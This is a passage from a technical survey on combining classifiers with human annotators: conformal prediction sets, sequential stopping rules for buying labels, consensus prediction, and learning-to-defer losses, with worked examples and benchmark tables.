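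If $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, the formula requires a score beyond the end of the list, so the set must include every class. Such a set is certain to contain the true label but does not help people. The rule of Bary and colleagues would then send every input to whoever is most accurate overall, which defeats the purpose of matching people to labels.

Deferring the hardest inputs first can keep the prediction sets for the other inputs small. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) give a toy example in which they defer the 15% of points that fit the classifier worst. The threshold for the remaining points becomes stricter, so their sets shrink for the same error rate. They note that this version ignores the annotator's ability, and they then learn a deferral policy that includes estimates of it.

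Neither method derives $\alpha$ from the price of a label or an error. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes this connection by deriving break-even thresholds for deferral from prediction sets, the cost of a human review and the reviewer's error rate. A simpler way to set $\alpha$ is to try several values on held-out inputs and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

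The VGG-11 results show how much this can differ from choosing $\alpha$ for accuracy. With an error cost of 10 and a label cost of 1, the classifier alone costs 0.76 per photograph. The most accurate setting reaches 99.57% accuracy and costs 0.67, nearly all of it for labels. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.014 to 0.045 and choosing workers at random lowers accuracy to 96.91%, but it also reduces the number of labels from 5,645 to 2,364 and the cost to 0.57. Choosing the best worker for the set at that higher $\alpha$ would probably cost even less, since it would need the same number of labels and should make fewer errors.

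## Asking one annotator at a time

A system that picks a whole group of annotators in advance pays for every answer, even when the first few make the rest unnecessary. If it instead asks one annotator at a time, it can combine each answer with the classifier's probabilities before deciding whether to pay for another. It could still ask everyone in the group regardless of their answers, so if its estimates are correct, the best sequential plan never costs more than the best group. Asking in sequence is slower, because each annotator has to wait for the one before.

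For one photograph, the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.95, dog 0.04 and deer 0.01. Two annotators are available. Each is right 80% of the time, like the one in the running example, and their errors are independent. A misclassification now costs 100 and a label costs 0.5. The probability of cat is above 8/9, the limit beyond which one label from this kind of annotator can't change the decision, so buying only one label wastes 0.5.

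Two answers of "dog" are enough to overturn "cat". The gain in expected accuracy is

$$0.04 \times 0.8^2 - 0.95 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0161 ,$$

which raises it from 0.950 to 0.966 and is worth 1.61. Buying both labels at once costs 1, so the net value is 0.61. But the second label matters only if the first annotator says "dog", which has a probability of 0.128. If the system buys the second label only then, it spends 0.5 + 0.064 on average, makes exactly the same decisions, and nets about 1.05.

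A third annotator of the same quality widens the gap:

| Plan | Expected accuracy | Average labels | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 0.950 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Two labels at once | 0.966 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Second label only after "dog" | 0.966 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Three labels at once | 0.979 | 3 | 1.35 |
| Up to three, stopping at the first "cat" | 0.979 | 1.31 | 2.20 |

### Rules that stop too early

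A rule that looks only one label ahead would never start on this photograph, because it values the first label at −0.5. The correct calculation works backwards from the last label the system could buy. Let $p$ be the current class probabilities and $V_n(p)$ the lowest expected cost from here on if the system can buy up to $n$ more labels. Then

$$V_n(p) = \min\Bigl\{\, C\,(1 - \max_j p_j), \;\; \min_a \Bigl[ c_a + \sum_i P_a(i)\, V_{n-1}(p^{a,i}) \Bigr] \Bigr\} ,$$

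where $a$ runs over the annotators who haven't answered yet, $P_a(i)$ is the probability that $a$ answers $i$, and $p^{a,i}$ is the merged vector after that answer. The first term is the cost of stopping, and it is the only term when $n = 0$. A one-step rule replaces $V_{n-1}$ with the cost of stopping right after the next answer, so it misses any value that depends on a further label.

This mistake can make a system useless. Kamar and Horvitz (2013) studied Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort pictures of galaxies into six classes, in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*. Each galaxy had 44 votes on average. The target was the answer that at least 80% of the voters agreed on, or "undecidable" if there was none. Their model predicted this answer with 88% accuracy before any votes and about 98% after all of them, so the votes were valuable. Yet one-step rules did exactly as well as asking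 nobody, because no single vote could change the model's first prediction.

Solving the equation exactly is infeasible for 44 votes, so Kamar and Horvitz simulate a complete run of votes, draw a true answer from the model's probabilities at the end of the run, and use it to calculate what stopping at each earlier point would have earned. Averaging many runs gives the value of continuing. With a reward of $1 for a correct answer and a price of 0.01 cents per vote, the method was as accurate as collecting every vote but needed only 54% of them.

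More recent work finds a smaller but still substantial disadvantage to looking only one step ahead. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a label somebody has already given and can accept it, pay for a check, pay for a new label, send the item for a final ruling or leave it unresolved. Planning several actions ahead reduced the expected loss by an average of 10.05% compared with a one-step rule.

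### Stopping at a threshold

Many systems keep asking annotators, without planning ahead, until the probability of the top class passes a chosen threshold. The idea goes back to Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945, which collects observations until the evidence for one of two hypotheses is strong enough. With two equally common classes and annotators who are right 80% of the time, each vote changes the odds by a factor of four. If the threshold is 98%, the system stops when one class leads by three votes. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) presents stopping rules for crowdsourcing that use scores of each worker's past quality. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) extends Wald's test to also choose which worker to ask next.

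A threshold avoids the trap in the cat example. Suppose the system keeps asking its two annotators until some class has a probability of at least 0.96. It buys the first label because 0.95 is below the threshold. An answer of "cat" raises the probability of cat to 0.99 and the system stops, but after "dog" or "deer" it buys a second label. The second label is wasted after "deer", but the net value is still 0.99, close to the best possible value, 1.05.

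The method can work without a classifier or any known answers. In *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025), Bary, Godelaine and colleagues ask two experts about each case, then keep adding the next expert in the ranking until confidence in the merged label is high enough. They estimate each expert's accuracy from past answers using expectation-maximisation. Their method needed up to 50% fewer answers than a non-adaptive version, with comparable accuracy.

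Thresholds have two weaknesses. They don't depend on whether more answers would help, so a photograph that everybody finds hard can use up the whole pool. They also rely on the estimated probability being right, and mistakes that annotators share inflate that estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that if a bias persistently favours a wrong label, a system that treats the judgements as independent can become arbitrarily confident in that label.

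### Counting the classifier as extra votes

The first weakness matters less when the target is the consensus of a fixed pool, since asking everyone in the pool always determines the label. The task is then to predict how the annotators not yet asked would vote. Showalter and colleagues predict this by treating the classifier's output as a number of votes already cast.

They assume that each photograph divides opinion in some unknown proportion, and that every annotator's vote is a random draw from that division. Before anyone votes, class $j$ has

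$$\alpha_j = \theta \, \frac{m_j(x)^{\tau_j}}{\sum_k m_k(x)^{\tau_k}} + \phi$$

imaginary votes. Here $\theta$ is the number of votes the classifier's prediction is worth, $\phi$ (a single number here, not a confusion matrix) gives every class a small minimum, and the exponents $\tau_j$ recalibrate the classifier separately for each class. If $v_j$ real votes have gone to class $j$ so far, the next vote goes to it with probability

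$$\frac{\alpha_j + v_j}{\sum_k (\alpha_k + v_k)} .$$

Applying this formula repeatedly gives the probability of every possible final count, known as the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution.

For the photograph in the running example, let $\theta = 4$ and every $\tau_j = 1$, and ignore $\phi$. The 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 become 2.4, 1.4 and 0.2 imaginary votes. In a pool of three people, with ties broken at random, the chances of each class winning are:

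| Votes so far | Running totals (cat, dog, deer) | Cat wins | Dog wins | Deer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.4, 1.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| dog | 2.4, 2.4, 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| dog, cat | 3.4, 2.4, 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| dog, dog | 2.4, 3.4, 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The system stops asking annotators when the leading class's chance of winning passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, it would ask a second person after the first said "dog", and stop if the second agreed.

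$\theta$ also expresses how much annotators agree with each other. After one vote for dog, the chance that the next vote is also for dog is 0.78 if $\theta = 0.5$, 0.48 if $\theta = 4$, and 0.36 if $\theta = 100$. A low value therefore suits annotators who usually agree with each other, even when they disagree with the classifier. Showalter and colleagues learn $\theta$, $\phi$ and the exponents from the votes they have bought, without ground truth. They refit every 20 images, using at most the latest 500.

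Showalter and colleagues tested two versions. One predicts the winner in the actual pool, as in the table. The other treats the pool as infinitely large, which simplifies the computation but ignores that two matching votes out of three settle the label. Varying the threshold produces a curve of error against average labels per image. On CIFAR-10H, with pools of 3 and 50 composite annotators and classifiers that were about 50%, 70% and 85% accurate, the infinite version had clearly lower error than all the baselines for the same average number of labels. The finite version was less consistent. With 50 annotators and the two weaker classifiers, it was hardly better than buying a random number of votes, which they attribute to the sampling it needs for its estimates.

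The baselines were weak, though, because once one vote has been bought, they drop the classifier's prediction and output the most common vote. Some of the advantage must therefore come from combining the classifier with the votes, which Kerrigan and colleagues had already shown to work, and not from better decisions about when to stop. A more informative comparison is with the same model when $\theta$, $\phi$ and the exponents are all fixed at 1. That version sometimes performed best, but its results varied much more between settings.

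Learning those values mattered most when conditions changed. In one test on ImageNet-16H, 1,200 clean images came first and 1,200 very noisy ones followed. These are the error rates at an average of about one label per image:

| Method | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Random number of votes | 13.2% | 40.0% |
| More votes when the classifier is uncertain | 9.4% | 28.6% |
| Showalter and colleagues, all values fixed at 1 | 5.6% | 19.7% |
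| Showalter and colleagues, learned values, infinite pool | 5.5% | 11.5% |

The average covers the whole sequence, so a method can ask for fewer labels on the clean images and more on the noisy ones. The version with learned values did this, which probably explains much of its lead in the last column.

Ties limit how low these error rates can go. If three people give three different labels, the experiment picks the "consensus" at random, so nobody can predict it. With pools of three on ImageNet-16H, the lowest possible error was 10.03%, which implies that all three people disagreed on about 15% of the images. The minimum was 2.92% with six people and below 0.5% on CIFAR-10H.

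### Choosing the next person

Showalter and colleagues treat annotators as interchangeable and ask them in random order. This wastes labels when annotators differ as much as the Chaoyang pathologists do. Kelly and colleagues extend the approach to named annotators whose votes may be correlated with each other and with the classifier.

Their model gives every annotator a hidden set of scores for each image, one for each class except the last, which express how strongly that person leans towards the class. The classifier has such scores too, but they are visible. All the scores together follow one multivariate normal distribution, whose covariances record who tends to lean the same way on which classes. An answer from one radiologist can therefore change the prediction for another who usually agrees with them. The system estimates the consensus by simulation:

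1. Draw many plausible settings of the model, given the votes on earlier images.
2. For each setting, draw the annotators' hidden scores, given the classifier's scores on this image.
3. Draw a vote for everyone who hasn't answered, and find the winner among the real and simulated votes together.
4. Weight each simulation by how probable its scores make the real votes. The weighted share of simulations that a class wins is its probability of being the consensus.

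To choose the next annotator, the system tries every possible answer from every remaining annotator and reruns the simulation for each one. It then asks the annotator whose answer should leave the least uncertainty on average, measured by the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$. It stops asking when the estimated chance of predicting the wrong consensus falls below a threshold $e$.

Entropy is a sensible measure here because an answer can lower the expected entropy even when it can't yet change the decision. For the photograph with a 0.95 probability of cat, one label leaves the expected accuracy unchanged but lowers the expected entropy from 0.32 to 0.22 bits. The selection rule considers only the next answer, but the error threshold determines when to stop, so the system can keep asking when a one-step cost rule would stop.

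Kelly and colleagues compared their method with the infinite-pool version of the earlier one, modified to favour annotators who had often agreed with the consensus. These are the average numbers of labels per image at which each method made no errors:

| Dataset | People in the pool | Kelly and colleagues | Modified earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-Ray | 5 | 2.55 | 3.16 |
| Chaoyang | 3 | 1.58 | 1.82 |

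The savings are 19% and 13%. Without prediction, reaching a majority takes at least three votes in a pool of five and two in a pool of three. On the X-rays, the earlier method therefore did little better than asking until three radiologists agreed.

Reaching zero error is expensive. The third Chaoyang pathologist agrees with the consensus on 99.2% of images, so always asking that person would cost one label per image and leave 0.8% errors. Removing those errors takes another 0.58 labels per image, or about 70 labels per error. Unless an error costs more than 70 labels, it would be cheaper to find the best pathologist and ask only that person. The results come from 12 runs of 250 images each. The X-ray runs drew repeatedly on the same 810 images, so 12 runs without an error are weaker evidence than they would be on fresh images.

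The system asks more at first, while it learns about the annotators. With $e = 0.01$, the average number of people asked per image fell on all four datasets:

| | ChestX-Ray | Chaoyang | CIFAR-10H | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 images | 2.56 | 2.10 | 1.98 | 2.07 |
| Last 50 images | 1.57 | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.32 |

The steepest fall is on CIFAR-10H, where the simulated annotators' weak classes are easy to exploit.

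The estimated error rates were reliable, with an expected calibration error of at most 0.9% at a threshold of 0.05 and below 0.1% at a threshold of 0.01. This is partly automatic, because if the system stops only when it is at least 99% sure and is right at least 99% of the time, its confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than one point. The more useful finding is that the actual error rate stayed well under the threshold, so a manager can set the threshold $e$ in advance and expect an error rate below it.

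Kelly and colleagues also tested a sudden drop in image quality, from 125 low-noise ImageNet-16H images to 125 high-noise ones. For this test, the system learned only from the latest 50 images. The number of questions per image jumped when the noisy images began, then fell as the system adapted, but stayed above its earlier level. The system made no errors in either half. One simulated annotator made the test easier because its agreement with the consensus fell only from 100% to 98.7%, while another's fell from 89.9% to 64.5%.

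### Predicting a vote instead of the truth

All these error rates are measured against the pool's consensus. A second baseline, the confusion-matrix method of Kerrigan and colleagues extended to several people, never reached zero error even after asking everyone, because it treats votes as evidence about a label that exists independently of them. In the earlier example with two votes for deer and one for cat, the merged probabilities favour cat, at 0.57. Cat is the better answer if the target is the animal in the picture, but if the target is the consensus of those three people, the answer is deer and no calculation is needed.

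The baseline's failure therefore doesn't show that confusion matrices are a bad choice in general. Its errors that remain after every annotator has answered would have been removed by a one-line rule: output the majority label once the remaining votes can't change it.

Predicting individual votes also lets the system estimate any function of those votes, not only the majority. A hospital screening for a rare, deadly disease might order more tests if even one of five radiologists would call the scan abnormal. Kelly and colleagues tried this rule on the X-rays, along with one that requires all five to call the scan abnormal. The one-vote rule began with a higher error than a majority vote, but its error fell faster with each question because a single "abnormal" decides the result. The unanimous rule took more questions on average because a positive result needs all five votes.

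Kelly and colleagues warn that their system can predict a consensus without asking anyone, which could lead people to believe experts had looked at a case when none had. They say the method isn't directly suitable for high-stakes decisions that require human involvement. A system that reports "consensus: normal" should at least report how many radiologists voted.

### Unequal prices and heavy computation

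Showalter and colleagues and Kelly and colleagues both assume that every person costs the same and the classifier is free. For cases where prices differ, Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs*, show that rules based on each person's expected information divided by their price, such as asking whoever has the highest ratio, can be very wasteful.

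Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and the system has to rule out both dog and deer. One source charges 1 per answer and helps only to rule out dog. Another charges 10 and helps only to rule out deer. Each answer provides one bit of evidence, and the system needs five bits against each rival, so asking each source five times is enough and costs 55. A rule that balances information per unit of price across the two rivals asks the expensive source ten times as often as the cheap one. By the time it has five cheap answers, it has bought 50 expensive ones and spent 505. A better rule maximises the expected information from the whole mix of questions divided by the mix's expected price. In simulations, the better rule cut costs by up to 90% compared with the balancing rule, and by up to 50% compared with ignoring prices.

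The theory behind this rule assumes that a source can supply fresh, independent answers for as long as necessary, which five radiologists who each read a scan once can't do. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* makes the same point about limits on the number of labels, so it plans backwards from the last label. The follow-up by the same three researchers, *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025), allows for prices that vary at random and for cancelling a request before the answer arrives, which would suit payment by the minute.

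The classifier may cost money too, for instance if it is a large language model. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system choose between the classifier's judgement, a person's, or the classifier's followed by a person's. In their main example, this cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of using only people or only the classifier, depending on the price of human review. But their method tests whether the share of, say, faulty programs in a large collection is high or low, rather than deciding the label of each item.

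The method of Kelly and colleagues also becomes harder to fit as the number of classes or people grows. The number of hidden scores is the number of classes minus one, times the combined number of people and classifiers. Chaoyang has 3 × 4 = 12 hidden scores, which gives 66 correlations to estimate. Ten classes, ten people and one classifier would give 99 scores and 4,851 correlations. Kelly and colleagues used only image datasets, with at most four classes and five people, and suggest a simpler covariance structure for larger problems.

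Each update of their model runs three chains of 3,500 simulation steps, and choosing the next person takes another simulation for each possible answer from each candidate. They update the model after each of the first 20 images, then every 10 images up to 100, and every 50 after that. The test where the noise changed needed an update after every image. For a large pool of similar annotators, the infinite-pool method of Showalter and colleagues takes much less computation, since it fits only two numbers and one exponent per class.

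## Training a model to choose the annotator

The methods so far mostly calculate whom to ask from confusion matrices, which can't show who is best at recognising dogs in blurred photographs. Learning to defer trains a network to choose the annotator. Because the network takes the photograph as input, it can learn who is best at such images if it has enough of each annotator's answers.

In the usual design, the network has one output per class and one per annotator. If the classes are cat, dog and deer, and the only annotator is Ann from the earlier example, the network has four outputs. If the largest output belongs to a class, the system answers with that class. If Ann's is the largest, the system asks her and her answer is final.

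### Why training needs a substitute loss

The aim is a low total cost. For an input $x$ with true class $y$, the cost of the network's decision is

$$\begin{cases} C & \text{if it answers with a wrong class,} \\ 0 & \text{if it answers with the right class,} \\ c_a + C \cdot \mathbf{1}[h_a(x) \neq y] & \text{if it defers to annotator } a, \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Networks learn by small adjustments in the direction that lowers the loss, and this cost doesn't provide a direction. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, the output for cat is 2.0, and Ann, who would label it correctly, has an output of 1.9. Raising her output to 1.95 would be a step in the right direction, but the system would still answer "cat", so the cost wouldn't change. It changes only when her output passes 2.0, and then it jumps. Mao, Mohri and Zhong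 (2025) give these jumps as the reason why minimising the cost directly is intractable for most kinds of model.

Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that should lead to the same decisions when it is as low as possible. Mozannar and Sontag proposed the standard one for a single annotator in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, and Verma and colleagues extended it to several annotators in 2023. It uses the softmax function, which turns all the outputs into positive shares $q$ that sum to 1. The loss for one input is

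$$-\log q_y(x) \; - \sum_{a \,:\, h_a(x) = y} \log q_a(x) .$$

The first term raises the share of the true class. The sum adds a similar term for every annotator who labelled the input correctly.

The running example shows why this works. Suppose that, of many photographs like the one in the example, 60% show cats, 35% dogs and 5% deer, and that Ann is right on 80% of them. The average weights on the four logarithms in the loss are then 0.60 for cat, 0.35 for dog, 0.05 for deer and 0.80 for Ann. The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these weights. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.80, gives cat a share of 0.33, dog 0.19, deer 0.03 and Ann 0.44. Ann's share is the largest, so the system defers to her. This is the right choice when labels are free, because she is right 80% of the time and the classifier only 60%. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that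 can represent any function.

Dividing Ann's share by the remaining share gives her accuracy, $0.44/(1 - 0.44) \approx 0.80$. But the loss doesn't limit this ratio to 1, so if training stops when her share is 0.60, the formula gives an accuracy of 150%. A one-vs-all loss avoids this by training a separate yes-or-no output for each class and each annotator. Its class probabilities don't have to sum to 1, which makes them harder to compare with an annotator's accuracy.

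### Adding the price of a label

When labels have a price, each option's weight in the loss becomes the highest possible cost minus the cost of that option. If an error costs 1 and a label costs 0.1, the highest possible cost is 1.1, which is the cost of paying an annotator who is wrong. The average weights are then 0.70 for cat, 0.45 for dog, 0.15 for deer and 0.80 for Ann. The price raises each class's weight by 0.1 and leaves Ann's unchanged, so the system defers to her only if her accuracy exceeds the classifier's top probability by more than the price of her label.

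The extra 0.1 goes to every class, including those that are clearly wrong. This adds 0.3 to the total weight when there are three classes, but 100 when there are 1,000, far more than the total weight of 1 from the true labels. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known cause of underfitting, in which the classifier learns the classes poorly because the correct class hardly stands out from the others. The paper cites two earlier remedies: correcting the deferral decision after training, and using the network's intermediate predictions to remove the extra weight.

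### Training together or in two stages

The losses above train the classifier and the deferral decision together. Mao also describes training them in two stages. The first stage trains a classifier with an ordinary loss or takes an existing one. The second keeps the classifier fixed and trains a separate model, often called a router, to choose between the classifier and the annotators. The router treats the classifier as one more annotator. Suppose an error costs 10 and a label costs 1. If the classifier calls a photograph of a dog a cat and Ann calls it a dog, choosing the classifier costs 10 and choosing Ann costs 1. The router learns from many such examples which option is likely to be cheapest for a new photograph.

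Two-stage training can't damage the classifier, and it works with a model that can't be retrained, such as a commercial one used by a hospital. Only the second stage needs the annotators' answers. Joint training, by contrast, lets the classifier specialise. If a small network can't learn both dog breeds and bird species well, and the annotators are good at birds, joint training can focus it on dogs. A classifier trained in advance has divided its capacity without regard to what the annotators know.

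### More annotators, more errors

Liu and colleagues found that, with joint training, adding annotators to the team often makes the system worse, even when labels are free and the system could ignore the new members. In one test, they simulated specialists for ImageNet's dog photographs. Each was right 88% of the time on five breeds of their own and 75% on other dogs, and guessed at everything else. Adding specialists in new breeds made the team strictly more capable, but the system's errors rose.

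Their explanation is that every annotator adds weight to the total. If ten annotators are each right on 80% of the photographs in the running example, the total weight is 1 + 8 = 9. The shares of cat and dog shrink to 0.067 and 0.039, and the gap between them falls to 0.03, from 0.14 when Ann was the only annotator. The best decision doesn't change, but the network has to learn much smaller differences.

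Their remedy, PiCCE (Pick the Confident and Correct Expert), adds a term for only one annotator per input. Among the annotators who labelled the input correctly, it picks the one whose output is currently largest. The total weight is then 1 plus the probability that at least one annotator is right, which can't exceed 2, so the share of cat in the example stays at 0.30 or more however large the team is. These are the teams' error rates with and without PiCCE:

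| Dataset | Annotators | Softmax loss | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all loss | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, simulated specialists | 4 | 42.74% | 42.10% | 45.77% | 42.41% |
| | 20 | 48.00% | 41.32% | 66.56% | 42.25% |
| MiceBone | 2 | 15.17% | 15.23% | 14.91% | 14.06% |
| | 8 | 16.72% | 13.35% | 16.72% | 13.03% |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 1.32% | 1.22% | 1.51% | 1.46% |
| | 8 | 3.35% | 2.04% | 2.48% | 1.02% |

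The MiceBone image dataset has eight real annotators. Chaoyang has only three pathologists, so a team of eight must include constructed annotators. PiCCE reduced errors in every large team, but with the softmax loss on Chaoyang, the error rate still rose as the team grew.

The explanation also fits the one-vs-all loss less well than the other loss. One-vs-all outputs don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding annotators can't shrink the classes' shares, yet it hurt this loss most on ImageNet. Perhaps the annotators' terms in the loss instead dominate the training of the layers that all the outputs share.

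### Separate outputs for classes and annotators

Montreuil and colleagues argue that several training problems come from treating annotators as extra classes. Classes are mutually exclusive, since a photograph of a cat isn't a photograph of a dog, but all the annotators can be right about the same photograph.

An input that $n$ annotators label correctly contributes $1 + n$ terms to the softmax loss. If six of eight annotators are right, the input counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Inputs that nearly every annotator labels correctly therefore get the most weight, although the decision to ask matters most on difficult inputs.

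PiCCE limits this effect but can lower the output for an annotator who was right. Suppose Ann and Cora both recognise a dog, and Ann's output is slightly larger. PiCCE adds a term only for Ann, and since the shares must sum to 1, training lowers Cora's output, which widens Ann's lead for the next dog. In a simulation with a specialist who was useful only on rare inputs, PiCCE never chose the specialist on inputs that both annotators had labelled correctly. PiCCE is guaranteed to find the best annotator only if adding this person to any group raises the chance of at least one right answer by more than adding anyone else would. This condition can fail if the best annotator mostly gets the same inputs right as the group's other members.

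Montreuil and colleagues propose a network with two separate parts. One part gives class probabilities $p(x)$ that sum to 1. The other gives each annotator $a$ a separate estimate $u_a(x)$, between 0 and 1, of the chance that this person is right. With $t_a = 1$ if the annotator labelled the input correctly and 0 if not, the loss for $M$ annotators is

$$-\log p_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{M} \sum_{a} \Bigl[ t_a \log u_a(x) + (1 - t_a) \log\bigl(1 - u_a(x)\bigr) \Bigr] ,$$

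where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the annotators' part gets. The system defers to the annotator with the largest $u_a(x)$ if it exceeds the largest class probability. Otherwise it uses the classifier. One annotator's answers have no direct effect on another's output or on the class outputs, though they can still interfere through any shared layers that training adjusts.

Because these outputs are ordinary probabilities, the system can account for prices after training. It can pick the annotator with the largest $u_a(x) - c_a/C$ and compare that value with the largest class probability. If a price changes, the network doesn't need retraining.

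### Results on CIFAR-10H

Montreuil and colleagues compared the losses on CIFAR-10H with randomly drawn teams of 5, 10 and 20 workers. They took a network trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, kept it fixed and trained only a final layer. They used 6,000 of the 10,000 test photographs to train that layer, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. These are the results with 20 workers, averaged over five draws. The last column is the cost per photograph if an error costs 10 and a label 1.

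| Loss | Team accuracy | Classifier's own accuracy | Classifier-only share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 96.1% | 88.9% | 53.0% | 0.86 |
| PiCCE | 95.3% | 89.0% | 39.9% | 1.07 |
| One-vs-all | 95.6% | 89.0% | 33.5% | 1.11 |
| Classifier alone | 88.8% | 88.8% | 100% | 1.12 |
| Softmax | 95.1% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 1.31 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 94.9% | 47.0% | 0.2% | 1.51 |
| Mao and colleagues | 94.8% | 4.5% | 0% | 1.52 |

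The asymmetric softmax is an earlier attempt to fix the estimates of annotators' accuracy, but those estimates still depend on the class outputs. Its classifier was 89.0% accurate with five workers and 47.0% accurate with twenty. The spread between draws was 43.5 points, so training must have failed completely in some draws and worked in others.

The differences in team accuracy are small. The separate outputs beat the one-vs-all loss by 0.5 points, but results for each loss varied by about that much between draws. The number of labels differs far more. The system with separate outputs asked annotators about 47% of the photographs, while the softmax version asked about 82% and was slightly less accurate. None of these systems was trained to account for the price of a label, so the costs in the table are higher than they need to be.

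About 98% of the workers' answers are the filled-in guesses described earlier, which don't depend on whether a photograph is blurred. They must depend on the true class, because deferring every photograph gave 94.8% accuracy. The experiment therefore tests whether training stays stable as the team grows, but not whether the model can learn which workers are good at which photographs.

The last row of the table shows that a loss with a theoretical guarantee may still do badly in practice. When labels are free, the loss of Mao and colleagues is 1 minus the combined share given to the true class and all the annotators who were right. Unlike the earlier losses for several annotators, it has a guarantee that if some network of the chosen type makes no errors, minimising the loss finds such a network. But the loss is the same whichever of the right options gets the share, so giving nearly all of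 it to an annotator who is right 95% of the time brings the average loss down to about 0.05. In the tests by Montreuil and colleagues, models trained with this loss deferred every example on all three datasets. The guarantee applies only at the minimum of the loss, which training may never reach.

The separate outputs also did well when the simulated annotators were about 70% accurate and mostly right on the same photographs. With 32 annotators, the team was 91.9% accurate, compared with 90.8% for a classifier alone and 71.2% for the team trained with the softmax loss. The softmax system deferred about 70% of the photographs to annotators, although its own classifier was right 87% of the time.

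Montreuil and colleagues tested their system on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land, with five other models as the annotators. They report that the system was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But the classifier inside the system was 94.1% accurate, so the system would have been more accurate if it had never deferred to the annotators.

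### Learning how many people to ask

Three related systems also learn to merge people's answers with the classifier's probabilities. Zhang, Wells and Carneiro (2023), in *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans (LECOMH)*, let the system use the classifier alone or with one, two or three people. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier gives its class probabilities.
2. A selection network looks at the image and picks how many people to ask. The system then chooses those people at random.
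3. A small network takes the classifier's probabilities and the people's labels, with zeros in place of labels that the system didn't buy, and outputs the final class.

The loss is the usual classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the expected number of labels. Every label therefore costs the same, and a higher $\lambda$ makes the system ask for fewer labels. Choosing a whole number of people causes the same jumps as choosing an annotator, so training replaces the choice with a smooth approximation called the Gumbel softmax. The selection network almost always gave the highest probability to using the classifier alone, and the second highest to asking all three people.

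*Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) presents LECODU, which adds the options of using one, two or three people's labels without the classifier's probabilities. This makes seven options in total, and each label still costs one unit.

Neither system needs ground truth for training. CIFAR-10N, which has three human labels for each CIFAR-10 training photograph, supplies the labels, and *CROWDLAB*'s method turns them into one target label per photograph. For CIFAR-10N, those target labels were 98% accurate, while a majority vote was 91% accurate. The tests use randomly drawn CIFAR-10H labels. The classifier alone is right on 97.41% of the 10,000 test photographs, and these are the results as the number of purchased labels grows:

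| Labels bought | Deferral by confidence threshold | Deferral with the softmax loss | Deferral to one of several annotators | LECOMH | LECODU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.24% | 97.82% | 96.51% | 98.78% | 98.83% |
| 4,000 | 97.81% | 97.33% | 96.59% | 98.72% | 99.00% |
| 6,000 | 97.22% | 96.90% | 96.14% | 98.77% | 99.00% |
| 10,000 | 95.17% | 95.17% | 95.46% | 98.82% | 98.99% |

The deferral methods get worse as they buy more labels, because a random annotator is right only about 95% of the time and overrules a more accurate classifier. LECOMH and LECODU avoid this by merging the answers. They also choose well which photographs to have labelled. With 2,000 labels, LECODU removed more than half of the classifier's errors, while labelling random photographs could have corrected at most a fifth on average.

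LECODU's extra options add little here. It leads LECOMH by 0.05 to 0.28 points, and LECOMH could in principle match it by learning to ignore the classifier where that helps.

The first 2,000 labels raise LECODU's accuracy by 1.42 points, or about 14 labels per error avoided. If an error costs only as much as 10 labels, using the classifier alone would be cheaper. The next 2,000 labels add 0.17 points, or about 118 labels per error avoided.

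The simplest of the three deferral methods in the table, which defers when the classifier's largest probability is low, is also the best. At 2,000 labels it beat all six trained single-annotator methods in the comparison. The results show that merging beats deferral when people are less accurate than the classifier. But *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* doesn't test the product rule on the same labels, so the results don't show that a trained merging network is better than Bayes' rule.

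On Chaoyang, LECODU raised accuracy from the classifier's 82.44% to 98.13% with 0.2 labels per image. At most 20% of images can have received a label, so if the labels alone produced the gain, nearly four out of five labels must have gone to images that the classifier had misclassified. That seems unlikely, which suggests that part of the gain came from something else, such as the additional training.

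With simulated annotators who were right only half the time, LECODU was only slightly more accurate than the classifier alone (96.12% compared with 95.90%), even when it used an average of one label per photograph. The deferral methods, however, fell to about 50% accuracy.

### Choosing a named person under a target share

LECOMH and LECODU treat annotators as interchangeable, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Their CL2DC system, mentioned at the outset and published at the AAAI conference in 2026, chooses among named annotators instead. It can use the classifier, one annotator or both. A gating network gives each option a probability $g_k(x)$, and the main part of the loss is the average of the options' losses, weighted by these probabilities.

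Instead of a price per label, CL2DC has a target $\varepsilon$ for the classifier-only share. LECODU's price setting was hard to tune, because small changes could push the share to 0% or 100%. CL2DC adds the penalty

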